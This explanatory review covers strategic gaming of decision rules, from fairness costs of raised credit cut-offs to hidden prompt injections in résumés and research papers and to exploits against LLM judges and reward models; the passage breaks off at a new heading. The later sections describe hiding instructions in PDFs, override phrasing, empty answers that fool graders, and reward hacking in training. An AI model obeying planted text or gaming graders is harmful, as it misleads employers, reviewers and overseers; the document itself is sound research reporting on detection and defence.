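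How far to harden a rule depends on the case. An aid organisation that uses a classifier after a natural disaster shouldn't demand much from people who need help, but it also needs to avoid sending supplies to people who don't. A university might drop an entrance test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the test improves its decisions only slightly. Milli and colleagues also suggest raising a cut-off gradually, because people take time to learn how to game a new rule.

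### Where the theorem stops

The condition on costs is stricter than it looks, because it makes all features with the same likelihood of success equally costly to reach. Suppose a houseful of books and a good school record predict success equally well. The books are far easier to get, so the condition fails, and the theorem doesn't show how the burden would change if a school stopped counting books and relied on the record. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) makes a related objection. A student can raise a test score with a preparation course but can't change last year's grades, and nobody can trade a worse record of activities for a higher score.

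The theorem also assumes that the institution publishes its exact rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies a firm that announces several possible rules and commits to using one of them. The firm might say that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who want to be certain of passing have to prepare for both, which is easy for those already good at both but may be too much for the others.

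If the firm keeps the same rule, announcing more possibilities can only increase the burden, because a cautious candidate has to satisfy all of them. But the firm can choose its rule and its announcement together. In Hikri and Rosenfeld's experiments, which simulated users' behaviour, the most accurate models put a lower burden on deserving people than moderately accurate models did. This result depends on candidates preparing for the worst case, and many real candidates would presumably take a chance on one topic.

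### Credit scores of Black and white borrowers

An average can hide large differences between groups. Milli and colleagues defined the social gap as the burden on a disadvantaged group minus the burden on an advantaged one, and looked for it in 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled from 0 to 100, with records of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. Lenders typically required a score of 58 on this scale for their best interest rates.

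Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Whatever score one picks, at least as large a share of the Black repayers fell below it. Milli and colleagues then assumed that each extra point costs everybody the same amount $\alpha$. If $F_b(s)$ and $F_w(s)$ are the shares of Black and white repayers with scores below $s$, the gap at a cut-off $\tau$ is

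$$\mathcal{G}(\tau) = \alpha \int_0^{\tau} \big(F_b(s) - F_w(s)\big)\, ds$$

The difference inside the integral is never negative, so raising the cut-off cannot narrow the gap. In the study by Milli and colleagues, the gap grew throughout the range from 0 to 100, at every cost they tried.

Only the difference in scores comes from the data. The rest follows from the assumed cost, so doubling $\alpha$ doubles the gap. The data don't show anyone changing a score, or what doing so would have cost them. They do show that a lender that raises its cut-off to guard against gaming demands more, on average, of Black borrowers who would have repaid than of white borrowers who would have repaid, as long as each point costs Black borrowers at least as much.

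Raising a credit score may well be harder for Black borrowers than for white borrowers. Paying off debt raises a score, and higher earnings make that easier, so Milli and colleagues cite the wage gap between Black and white Americans as a reason to expect a difference. When they modeled points as harder for Black borrowers to gain, the gap in burden between the two groups grew faster as the lender raised its threshold.

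Unequal costs are enough to create a gap in burden between groups with identical scores. If each point costs one group in the lending example 0.2 instead of 0.1, its burden is twice the other group's, and raising the cut-off from 50 to 70 widens the gap from 0.42 to 1.14. A rule that treats both groups the same can also widen a gap between them. Many American universities let both men and women delay their tenure decision by a year after a child is born. Milli and colleagues cite evidence that this widened the gap between the shares of men and women who got tenure, apparently because the men did more research during the extra year.

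### When one group finds gaming harder

Hu and colleagues studied how unequal gaming costs affect decisions. In their model, the institution knows each group's costs but has to publish one rule for everybody, as discrimination law often requires.

Suppose everyone with an original score of 50 or more deserves a loan. To get one, applicants in a richer group will raise their scores by as much as 20 points, and those in a poorer group, for whom each point costs twice as much, by as much as 10. A cut-off of 70 would give loans to exactly the deserving applicants in the richer group, and a cut-off of 60 would do the same for the poorer one.

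| Cut-off | Mistakes in the richer group | Mistakes in the poorer group |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Accepts undeserving people from 40 to 50 | None |
| 65 | Accepts undeserving people from 45 to 50 | Rejects deserving people from 50 to 55 |
| 70 | None | Rejects deserving people from 50 to 60 |

A cut-off outside this range makes the same mistakes and more, so the lender has no reason to choose one. Wherever it sets the cut-off within the range, its mistakes about the richer group are all undeserved loans, and its mistakes about the poorer group are all undeserved rejections. Hu and colleagues proved that this holds for any sensible rule in their model, including rules that add up several features. How the lender weighs one kind of mistake against the other affects only where in the range its cut-off falls.

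If the two groups are equally large and scores are spread evenly, all cut-offs from 60 to 70 lead to the same number of mistakes. The number varies with the cut-off if points get harder or easier to add as the score rises. If each point is harder to add than the last, the lender makes the fewest mistakes with a cut-off of 70, and all of those mistakes fall on the poorer group.

### A subsidy that helps only the lender

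An obvious remedy is to pay part of the poorer group's costs, for instance by funding test preparation. Suppose the lender's cut-off is 70 and it starts paying half of what the poorer group spends on raising scores. People in that group can then add up to 20 points, so those who started between 50 and 60 get the loans they deserve. No applicant is worse off as long as the cut-off stays at 70.

But a subsidy can also give the lender a reason to move the cut-off. Hu and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups, whose scores are rescaled here to run from 0 to 100. Richer applicants deserve acceptance if they score at least 40 and poorer ones if they score at least 30, because the scores understate the poorer group's quality. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and each extra point costs less as the score rises.

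| | No subsidy | Lender pays 44% of the poorer group's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off for the lender | 39.8 | 54.6 |
| Richer group | Accepts undeserving people from 27.2 to 40 | No mistakes |
| Poorer group | No mistakes | Rejects deserving people from 30 to 34.8 |
| Wrong decisions, share of all applicants | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Before the subsidy, the lender kept its cut-off low to avoid rejecting too many poorer applicants. Paying part of their costs lets it raise the cut-off and still accept most of them. A poorer applicant who starts at 35 used to spend 0.47 to qualify and now spends 0.99, even after the lender's contribution. Richer applicants face the same higher cut-off without a subsidy. The change leaves some people in both groups worse off and nobody better off.

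Hu and colleagues proved only that a subsidy can leave the poorer group worse off, and found two further examples. In some cases this happened even when the lender counted a wrongful rejection as twice as bad as a wrongful acceptance. They point out that an institution can avoid this harm by offering the subsidy without changing its cut-off. The poorer group would therefore benefit more from a promise to keep the cut-off unchanged than from a generous subsidy without that promise.

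### What unchecked gaming costs honest people

An institution could answer that gaming causes the burden and that its stricter rule is only a response. The lending example supports this. A cut-off of 70 with gaming accepts exactly the same people as a cut-off of 50 without it. The only difference is that the fifth of applicants who started between 50 and 70 have spent an average of 1 each to raise their scores. Hu and colleagues likewise found cases in which the institution and both groups would all prefer that nobody could alter their features.

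Leaving the cut-off at 50 also harms people. The share of borrowers who default rises from 25% to 35%, and if the lender covers its losses by charging more interest, borrowers who never gamed the rule help pay for them. The harm is more direct when supplies are limited, as in the disaster relief example, where each person who games the rule may take supplies from someone in need. Accepting people who will default can also harm them, since a default can do lasting damage to their finances. For this reason, Milli and colleagues left undeserving applicants out of the social burden.

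The argument is weaker when applied to people who refuse to game a rule. A cut-off of 50 accepts 75% of the refusers who would repay, while a cut-off of 70 accepts only 51%. A stricter rule protects refusers from the effects of other people's gaming but rejects many of them because they don't game it. Milli and colleagues accept that a high burden could also be defended because the rule might lead people to make real improvements, a possibility their model leaves out.

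### Protecting the worst-off group

One remedy, proposed in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (Keswani and Celis, 2022), is to train a classifier to be as accurate as possible while keeping the difference in social burden between groups small. To do this, the institution needs a good estimate of how hard it is for each group to change the features the classifier uses.

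Ordinary fairness rules can leave one group with a much larger burden than another. A common rule requires a classifier to accept the same share of deserving people in every group. A classifier that rejects 10% of the deserving people in each of two groups satisfies this rule, even if those rejected miss the cutoff by 2 points in one group and 20 points in the other. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes this point and proposes minimising the burden on whichever group has the highest.

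Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, apply the same idea to wrong decisions instead of costs. Their minimax rule makes the highest error rate of any group as low as possible:

$$\min_{h}\; \max_{g}\; \Pr\left[h(\text{best response}) \ne y \mid \text{group } g\right]$$

In the example with a richer and a poorer group, cut-offs of 60 and 70 each misjudge 10% of one group and nobody in the other. A cut-off of 65 misjudges 5% of each group, so it is the minimax choice. But the misjudged people in the richer group get loans they don't deserve, while those in the poorer group are denied loans they deserve. Hu and colleagues criticized this pattern, which equal error rates can hide.

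Diana and colleagues assume that the institution knows each group's costs and that everyone belongs to exactly one group. Their method for separable costs is practical only for a few groups, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of groups. For other costs, they assume that the institution already has a procedure for finding accurate rules under gaming. In their experiments, they replaced that procedure with a simple shift of an ordinary linear classifier and still got a lower worst-group error than the comparison methods.

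### Similar treatment for similar people

Individual fairness requires that people with similar features get similar treatment, whatever group they belong to. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, proved that, under mild conditions, no fixed cut-off can achieve this when people game it. With a cut-off of 70, an applicant who starts at 50 spends 2 to reach it and gets a loan. One who starts at 49.9 spends nothing and gets none, so a difference of 0.1 changes both how much an applicant spends and whether they get the loan.

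Their solution is to draw the cut-off at random and cap the probability that it falls in any narrow range. A standard optimisation method then finds the most accurate distribution within that cap. If the cap is 5% for any one-point range, the lender does best by picking a cut-off between 60 and 80, with every value equally likely. Each additional point of original score between 40 and 60 then raises an applicant's chance of a loan by 5 percentage points, so there is no longer a sudden jump. Accuracy falls only from 75% to 74.7%, and the social burden rises slightly, from 1.14 to 1.17.

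But the treatment is similar only on average. If the lender draws separately for each applicant, two people who both start at 55 might get cut-offs of 60 and 70, and the second would have to spend three times as much as the first. Zuo and Khalili also assume that people respond to the cut-off after the draw, and that the cost of a change depends only on how much it raises the likelihood of a good outcome.

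Applicants can exploit a promise to treat similar people similarly. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, point out that an applicant who knows of someone the lender accepted can copy that person's features closely enough to claim the same decision. In their simulations, classifiers built on the assumption that everyone responds independently typically lost 2% to 4% in accuracy when people copied their peers. Training on simulated copying improved accuracy and consistency. The method needs an agreed measure of how similar two people are and a guess about which successful applicants each person can see.

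Estornell and others found earlier that a classifier trained to treat groups equally can also end up treating them less equally than an ordinary one after people respond to it, because the advantaged group exploits the adjustment. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue against hiding the fairness rule because, in their model, doing so leads to more rejections of qualified people and higher costs for both groups. They propose publishing a list of possible fairness rules without revealing which one is in force, and letting people work it out from the decisions they get. That requires people to apply many times under the same rule, which is more realistic for credit cards than for university places.

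## How are language models that screen applications and papers manipulated?

In models of strategic classification, applicants can change their own features but not the decision rule. When a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reads their documents, they may be able to change the rule too, because the language model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's documents as one piece of text. Job applicants and researchers have tried to exploit this by hiding text in résumés and papers so that software reads it but people don't see it.

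### Instructions and documents in one text

An employer who screens résumés with a language model gives the model a prompt, which is the text it responds to. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a simple prompt that tells the model to act as an expert recruiter and rank ten candidates, then gives the job advertisement and the ten résumés. The employer writes the instructions and the applicants write the résumés, but the model processes all of it as a single sequence of words.

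Developers train language models to follow instructions in a prompt, and a request inside a résumé can look much like one from the employer. A model may therefore carry out the applicant's request, even though a human recruiter would know that applicants don't decide how they are evaluated. A spammer can't manipulate a naive Bayes spam filter this way, because the filter only adds up the weights of words.

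Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, dates its rise to March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Outsiders can also imitate the special markers that developers use to show a model where instructions begin and end, and Lin notes that injected text works better when it includes these imitations.

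### What people see and what software reads

A PDF file stores the characters of a text along with their position, size and colour, which a viewer uses to draw the page. A program that extracts the text for a language model usually copies the characters and ignores how they look, so white words on a white page reach the model but not a recruiter. Tiny type, text beyond the edge of the page and text behind another element have the same effect, and ordinary software can produce all of them.

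Unlike a change to a photograph, hidden text doesn't have to be small, because people can't see it whatever its length. It also takes almost no effort to add.

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of hidden text. In instruction injection, the applicant gives the model an instruction, such as to disregard its task and recommend the candidate. In data injection, the applicant adds professional content, such as a list of programming tools, a job they may never have held, or requirements copied from the advertisement. The model then applies the employer's own rule to qualifications that no person can see on the page.

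Data injection is the same kind of gaming as filling an attic with unread books, and it doesn't depend on language models. Zhang and colleagues found hidden skills in résumés from 2019, when screening software still relied mainly on keywords. They count both data injection and injected instructions as prompt injection, so their totals include many résumés that contain no instructions.

### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

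Zhang and colleagues worked with hireEZ, a recruitment software company, which supplied two collections of résumés without names or contact details. One has 83,277 résumés from July 2024 to November 2025. The other has 113,405 from July 2019 to December 2025, gathered from several employers' applicant tracking systems.

The Hybrid Cascade Detector, one of two detectors built to catch this manipulation, first uses fixed rules to flag text that is smaller than about 4 points, almost the same colour as its background, or barely visible when the page is rendered. A language model then receives only the flagged excerpts and classifies each as an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident of formatting. Only about 2% of résumés reach the language model, so the method takes 1.35 seconds and costs a hundredth of a cent per résumé on average.

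The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer gives a picture of each page and the extracted text to a model that can read images, which is prompted to list any text missing from the picture. This takes 24.8 seconds and costs 1.3 cents. It can catch tricks that the fixed rules don't cover, but on long documents the model sometimes lists plainly visible text as missing.

Both detectors processed 62,029 résumés from the newer collection. The researchers then checked samples by hand.

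| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Injections found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Hybrid Cascade Detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Visual Discrepancy Analyzer only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Precision is the share of flagged résumés that really contain an injection. For the Hybrid Cascade Detector it is

$$\frac{517 + 0.60 \times 276}{517 + 276} = 86.1\%$$

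The same calculation gives 92.7% for the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer. The Hybrid Cascade Detector's false alarms were mostly decorative text, watermarks and unusual headers.

Detectors designed for prompt injection in general did much worse on a test set of 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained injections. PromptArmor found only seven of the 100, and PromptGuard found five. DataSentinel found 87 but also flagged nearly every ordinary résumé. A hidden list of skills reads just like a visible one, so a detector that looks only at the wording can hardly tell them apart. But the comparison favours the new detectors, because both had already flagged the 100 résumés used as test cases.

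### How common is it?

The researchers ran the cheaper Hybrid Cascade Detector on every résumé in the two collections. It flagged 2,030, or about 1% (1.19% in one collection and 0.91% in the other).

This is not quite the conservative lower bound that Zhang and colleagues call it. If the detector's precision was the same throughout, only about 1,750 of the 2,030 are real, which is 0.9% of all résumés. The number of missed injections is much less certain. If 3% of the résumés that neither detector flagged had contained an injection, a sample of 100 would still have had about a 5% chance of containing none. At that rate, the detectors would have missed around 1,800 cases in the newer collection, more than twice as many as they found there. The true rate could therefore be slightly under 1% or as high as about 4%.

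In the collection that goes back to 2019, the share of résumés that were flagged stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the newer collection, the share fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to 1.0% in late 2025, but the number of flagged résumés kept growing because more people were applying. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they didn't test either explanation.

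Data injection made up 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the newer collection and 95.7% in the older one. Hidden skills were the most common type. That leaves about 140 résumés with hidden instructions, or one in 1,400. Most of these combined several techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and then praising the candidate. None used the seemingly meaningless strings that researchers produce by optimising an attack against a particular model.

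Applicants may prefer hidden skills to hidden commands because the skills work on more kinds of software. Many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then match these against the job's requirements. The sorting could drop a command to hire the candidate, while an extra skill would go into the skills field.

The study doesn't show whether any of this helped anyone get a job. The résumés came without records of employers' decisions, and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live systems because doing so could have harmed real applicants.

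### What one sentence can gain

Baxi and colleagues measured how injections affected rankings in an artificial setting. They wrote ten résumés for an IT support job that required at least five years of experience, and had two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, rank them. They then added one sentence to one résumé and compared its rank before and after. The sentence was either descriptive, praising the candidate without mentioning any qualification, or instructive, telling the model to rate the candidate above all the others whatever the résumé contained.

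In one version, all ten candidates had five years of experience, and in the other, five of them had ten years. The table shows the average number of places gained over 100 rounds and, in brackets, the share of rounds in which the résumé moved up.

| Candidate with the added sentence | Model | Descriptive | Instructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 (86.2%) | 4.1 (85.4%) |
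| One of ten equals | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 (7.4%) | 2.4 (59.7%) |
| More experienced | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 (59.2%) | 2.0 (79.0%) |
| Less experienced | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 (41.0%) | 6.5 (93.2%) |
| More experienced | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 (13.6%) | 1.0 (49.0%) |
| Less experienced | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 (6.8%) | 2.6 (45.6%) |

Ten equal candidates have an average rank of 5.5, so even a sentence that always put a candidate first would raise them by only 4.5 places on average. It would move the candidate up in only 90% of cases, because one in ten is already first. With DeepSeek-V3.2, both the praise and the command came close to these limits. With GPT-4o-mini, the praise mostly had no effect, but the model often followed the command.

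Baxi and colleagues conclude that an injection can occasionally lift a weaker candidate above a stronger one. That understates the result for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the instructive sentence, where the less experienced candidates gained 6.5 places on average. Because nobody can finish higher than first, their average starting place must have been 7.5 or worse. It can't have been worse than 8, which is the average when five candidates take the bottom five of ten places. Their average finishing place was therefore between 1 and 1.5, ahead of nearly all the candidates with twice their experience.

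Praise was less reliable, moving the less experienced candidates up in only 41% of rounds. Their average gain across all rounds was 3.0 places, so when praise worked they rose more than seven places on average, enough to pass most of the stronger group.

The résumés differed only in experience, while real ones contain much more information for a model to use. The added sentences were also short and untailored. The experiment shows that such text can override a relevant qualification, but the effects may differ in size for other jobs or larger pools.

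### When many candidates inject

A ranking has a fixed number of places, so one candidate can rise only if others fall. Suppose $k$ of ten equal candidates add the same sentence, and the model puts all of them above the rest. Their average place improves from 5.5 to $(k+1)/2$, which is a gain of

$$\frac{10-k}{2}$$

The others lose $k/2$ places each on average.

| Candidates who inject | Their average gain | Average loss for the others |
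|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

The measured gains followed the same pattern, because a claim doesn't distinguish applicants when they all make it. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the gains shrank steadily as more résumés contained the sentence and came close to zero once about 80% did. The same happened with GPT-4o-mini and the instructive sentence.

Baxi and colleagues describe screening as more resilient when manipulation is widespread. Those who inject do gain less in that case, but the study didn't measure what happens to everyone else. In the simple calculation, when eight candidates in a pool inject, the two honest ones lose four places each. They would have to inject too just to keep their places, much as creditworthy applicants have to add points when a lender raises its cut-off. At the rate of about 1% found in the hireEZ résumés, most pools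 still have few or no injections, which is when injecting gains the most.

### Hidden keywords, invented jobs and false requirements

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested more kinds of manipulation on more models. They tried instructions, hidden keywords, invented experience and job manipulation, in which the résumé contains a false notice that the employer has relaxed its requirements. Using 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements, they asked each model to rate the candidate as a strong match, a potential match or no match. An attack succeeded if it raised the rating. The table gives success rates for some of the models, averaged over the four places in the profile where the manipulation was inserted.

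| Model | Instruction | Keywords | Invented experience | False requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |

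Newer models were not always safer, as GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was manipulated far more often than the older GPT-4o Mini. When GPT-5 Mini reasoned at length before answering, the average rate at which it was manipulated fell from about 95% to about 20%. However, the two settings are also described as using different prompting, which may explain part of the drop.

Hidden keywords were the most common type of manipulation in the hireEZ résumés, but they were the weakest attack on most of these models. Real applicants are either using a poor method or targeting older keyword software. Some of the lowest success rates may also be noise, since a model can give different answers when run twice on the same résumé.

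Screening is unreliable even without manipulation. On 463 unaltered pairs, a DeepSeek model accepted 80.3% of candidates as at least potential matches, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 19.9%. Three people with hiring experience judged 61 of the pairs and agreed on whether to accept or reject in only 41% of cases. The 19 candidates they unanimously rejected give a clearer test of the effect of an attack, which raised the models' acceptance rate for them from 5.3% to 42.2%.

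Adding a warning to the prompt to reject anyone trying to cheat lowered attack success by about 10 percentage points on average, but it also reduced the share of unaltered applications the model accepted from 46.2% to 33.7%. Mu and colleagues also trained a model to point out instructions that don't belong in a document. This lowered attack success slightly more and left acceptance of unaltered applications slightly higher, at 35.9%. Using both defenses lowered attack success by 26 points, but acceptance fell to 26.8%, so about four in ten of the honest candidates who would have passed no longer did.

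### Who is allowed to change the rule?

An employer may want a model to follow some instructions. A senior manager, for example, might have the authority to waive a requirement, while a recruiter or an applicant doesn't. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) therefore tested whether models follow instructions from people with the authority to give them and resist instructions from everyone else. They used four models with public weights: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B.

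Without protection, the models obeyed 65% of requests that staff had no authority to make. Explicit rules about permissions cut this to about 6%, and marking the user's text as separate from the system's instructions cut it further, to about 1%.

Roy and colleagues report that combining a warning with datamarking cut the overall success rate of instructions hidden in résumés from about 96% to below 6%. Datamarking replaces every space in the résumé with a special character, so that the model can tell throughout which words came from the applicant. Results varied widely between models, so an employer can't assume that a defence tested on one will protect another. The warning alone was enough for GPT-OSS-120B, and the combination worked well for MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the hidden instructions.

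Roy and colleagues also checked the reasons the models gave. In 93 of 2,191 comparisons, an attempt to influence the model reversed its decision, and every reversal came with a new fault in the justification, such as a missing qualification marked as met. New faults appeared in only 8 of the 2,098 comparisons where the decision stayed the same. A recruiter who read only the explanation would probably find it convincing, but would have a good chance of noticing the problem by comparing it with the résumé.

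The attacks were fixed in advance. Adaptive attacks, like those Nasr and colleagues used on other defences for language models, would probably succeed more often.

### Hidden prompts in research papers

Scientific journals and conferences ask researchers to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers use a language model to write the review. Lin cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences after ChatGPT came out. An author who suspects that a model will review their paper can try to manipulate it, as a job applicant can with a model that screens applications.

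In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that papers on arXiv, a public repository where researchers post their work, contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had. Ten contained only a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline of the whole review, with strengths to emphasise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention.

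The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) explains that the hidden prompts came to light because arXiv encourages authors to upload their source files and lets anyone download them. Conferences receive only finished PDFs, which the public usually doesn't see. Lin found no cases on four other repositories or in published papers, but an author could easily hide a prompt during review and delete it before making the paper public. The 18 cases found on arXiv therefore include only prompts that authors didn't delete.

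These particular prompts probably had little effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test with prompts from real papers. The model listed weaknesses despite the prompt's instruction not to, and it gave high ratings with or without the prompt. In Lin's own test, a hidden prompt had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

More careful attempts do work. According to the literature review in a paper called *ChatGPT* (2025), *Publish to Perish* went on to test its own prompts on 26 rejected papers and four commercial models, and the prompts reliably changed the tone of the reviews. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), which compared model reviews with human ones, also reports a high risk of manipulation. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99.

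### Misconduct or a trap for lazy reviewers?

Some authors admitted that the prompts were inappropriate, and one planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended them as a way to catch reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would not benefit the author. It could, for instance, tell the model to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer. All 18 prompts favoured the author, but many were almost identical, which suggests that researchers copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought. Lin therefore calls the prompts a questionable research practice, a term for conduct less serious than fabrication or plagiarism.

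In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) called hidden prompts scientific misconduct if they are meant to get a favourable review from a language model. ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use such models, but it didn't accept this as an excuse. It argued that an author who tries to bribe a reviewer is also guilty, even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes. ICML allowed hidden prompts that only detect the use of AI.

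Publishers had no common policy on reviewers' use of AI. In July 2025 Elsevier and Cell Press banned AI from peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added an official AI-written review, without a score, to the human reviews of every paper submitted to its 2026 conference. Lin favours this kind of controlled use over a ban that nobody can enforce, and also favours automatic checks that compare a paper's extracted text with what is visible on the page. A tool called PhantomLint already does this, much as the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer does for résumés.

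Conference organisers have since used hidden prompts themselves, to catch reviewers who use language models. Shah, who led an effort to put them in every paper submitted to ICML 2026, called the method "viable and feasible" in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference caught 506 reviewers who had used a language model after agreeing not to. Of these, 51 had done so in more than half of their reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers because the reviewer designated for the submission was among those caught. ICML says a person checked every flagged review.

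These cases are also evidence that language models in real use followed text hidden in PDFs in 2026. A prompt asking for a better score might not have worked as well, since adding a harmless phrase to a review is a much smaller request.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used the same method and drew complaints. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' version of her own paper. She told The Transmitter that the method was a "poor mechanism" that might catch some bad reviews but blamed reviewers too much for peer review's problems. Reviewers who find such a prompt could also mistake it for cheating by the author, so the NeurIPS committee has been telling reviewers who write in not to penalise the papers.

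## How are automated graders and reward models gamed?

Language models produce far more text than people can grade, so developers use other language models to grade it. An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, ranks or approves text. A reward model scores text to train another model. A person who expects a judge to read their text can add something that inflates the score. A model in training can also produce such text by chance and then repeat it constantly, because training makes high-scoring text more likely.

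### Scores that stand in for quality

A judge can assess a single text, choose between two or rank a longer list, as Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) explain in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Researchers use judges to compare language models on benchmarks such as MT-Bench. They also give a judge a question, a model's answer and a reference answer, and have it decide whether the two answers match. During training, the model receives a reward of 1 if the judge approves its answer and 0 if the judge rejects it.

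Other reward models learn from people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their choices. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A lead of 1 point means that people would choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points means 95%.

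The score is a proxy for quality, and it can be wrong in two ways. First, people may prefer an answer that only looks good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Second, the reward model may generalize incorrectly even when people's preferences are reasonable. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

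### Short phrases and empty answers

Adding certain phrases to a text can raise the score an LLM judge gives it. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for such phrases on FlanT5, a small open model. Their program tried each word in a vocabulary at the end of some sample texts, kept the word that raised the average score most, and repeated the search for the next word. For one task it needed only 40 sample summaries. The phrases also worked on larger judges, including ChatGPT, and could make them give top marks whatever the text said. Judges that compared two texts were much harder to game than judges that scored one text at a time.

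The models in that study are now old, but later judges accepted answers with even less content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) submitted ten answers with no content to judges that had been given the reference answer. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the rest were stock openings to worked solutions, in several languages. The table shows each judge's average approval rate for these answers across five sets of questions, and the highest rate for any one answer on any one set.

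| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Researchers trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM specifically to check answers. Results differ greatly between subjects, which the averages don't show. Claude 4 Sonnet never approved a blank space as an answer on a set of general questions, but did so 57.7% of the time on high-school mathematics.

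Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, which would not have revealed the problem. On ordinary answers, Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.88 for agreement with human graders and GPT-4o scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But Qwen2.5 72B approved the empty answers more than four times as often as GPT-4o did. Similarly, an image classifier's standard accuracy is a poor guide to its robust accuracy.

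One possible explanation is that the judge solves the problem itself, finds that its own solution matches the reference, and overlooks that the submitted answer contains no solution. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5 72B's false-positive rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to make sense of the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

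People who game a judge can also use longer text, such as instructions to the judge or invented reasoning, much as applicants do in manipulated résumés. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried 15 attacks, including an empty answer, on 13 models. An attack that combined several tricks worked best and carried over well from one model to another. Standard attacks had little effect on a commercial judge on Alibaba's cloud platform, but optimised text followed by a long suffix substantially raised its scores. Encryption and digital signatures don't protect against these attacks, because the text comes from the person entitled to submit it.

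### When more optimisation makes answers worse

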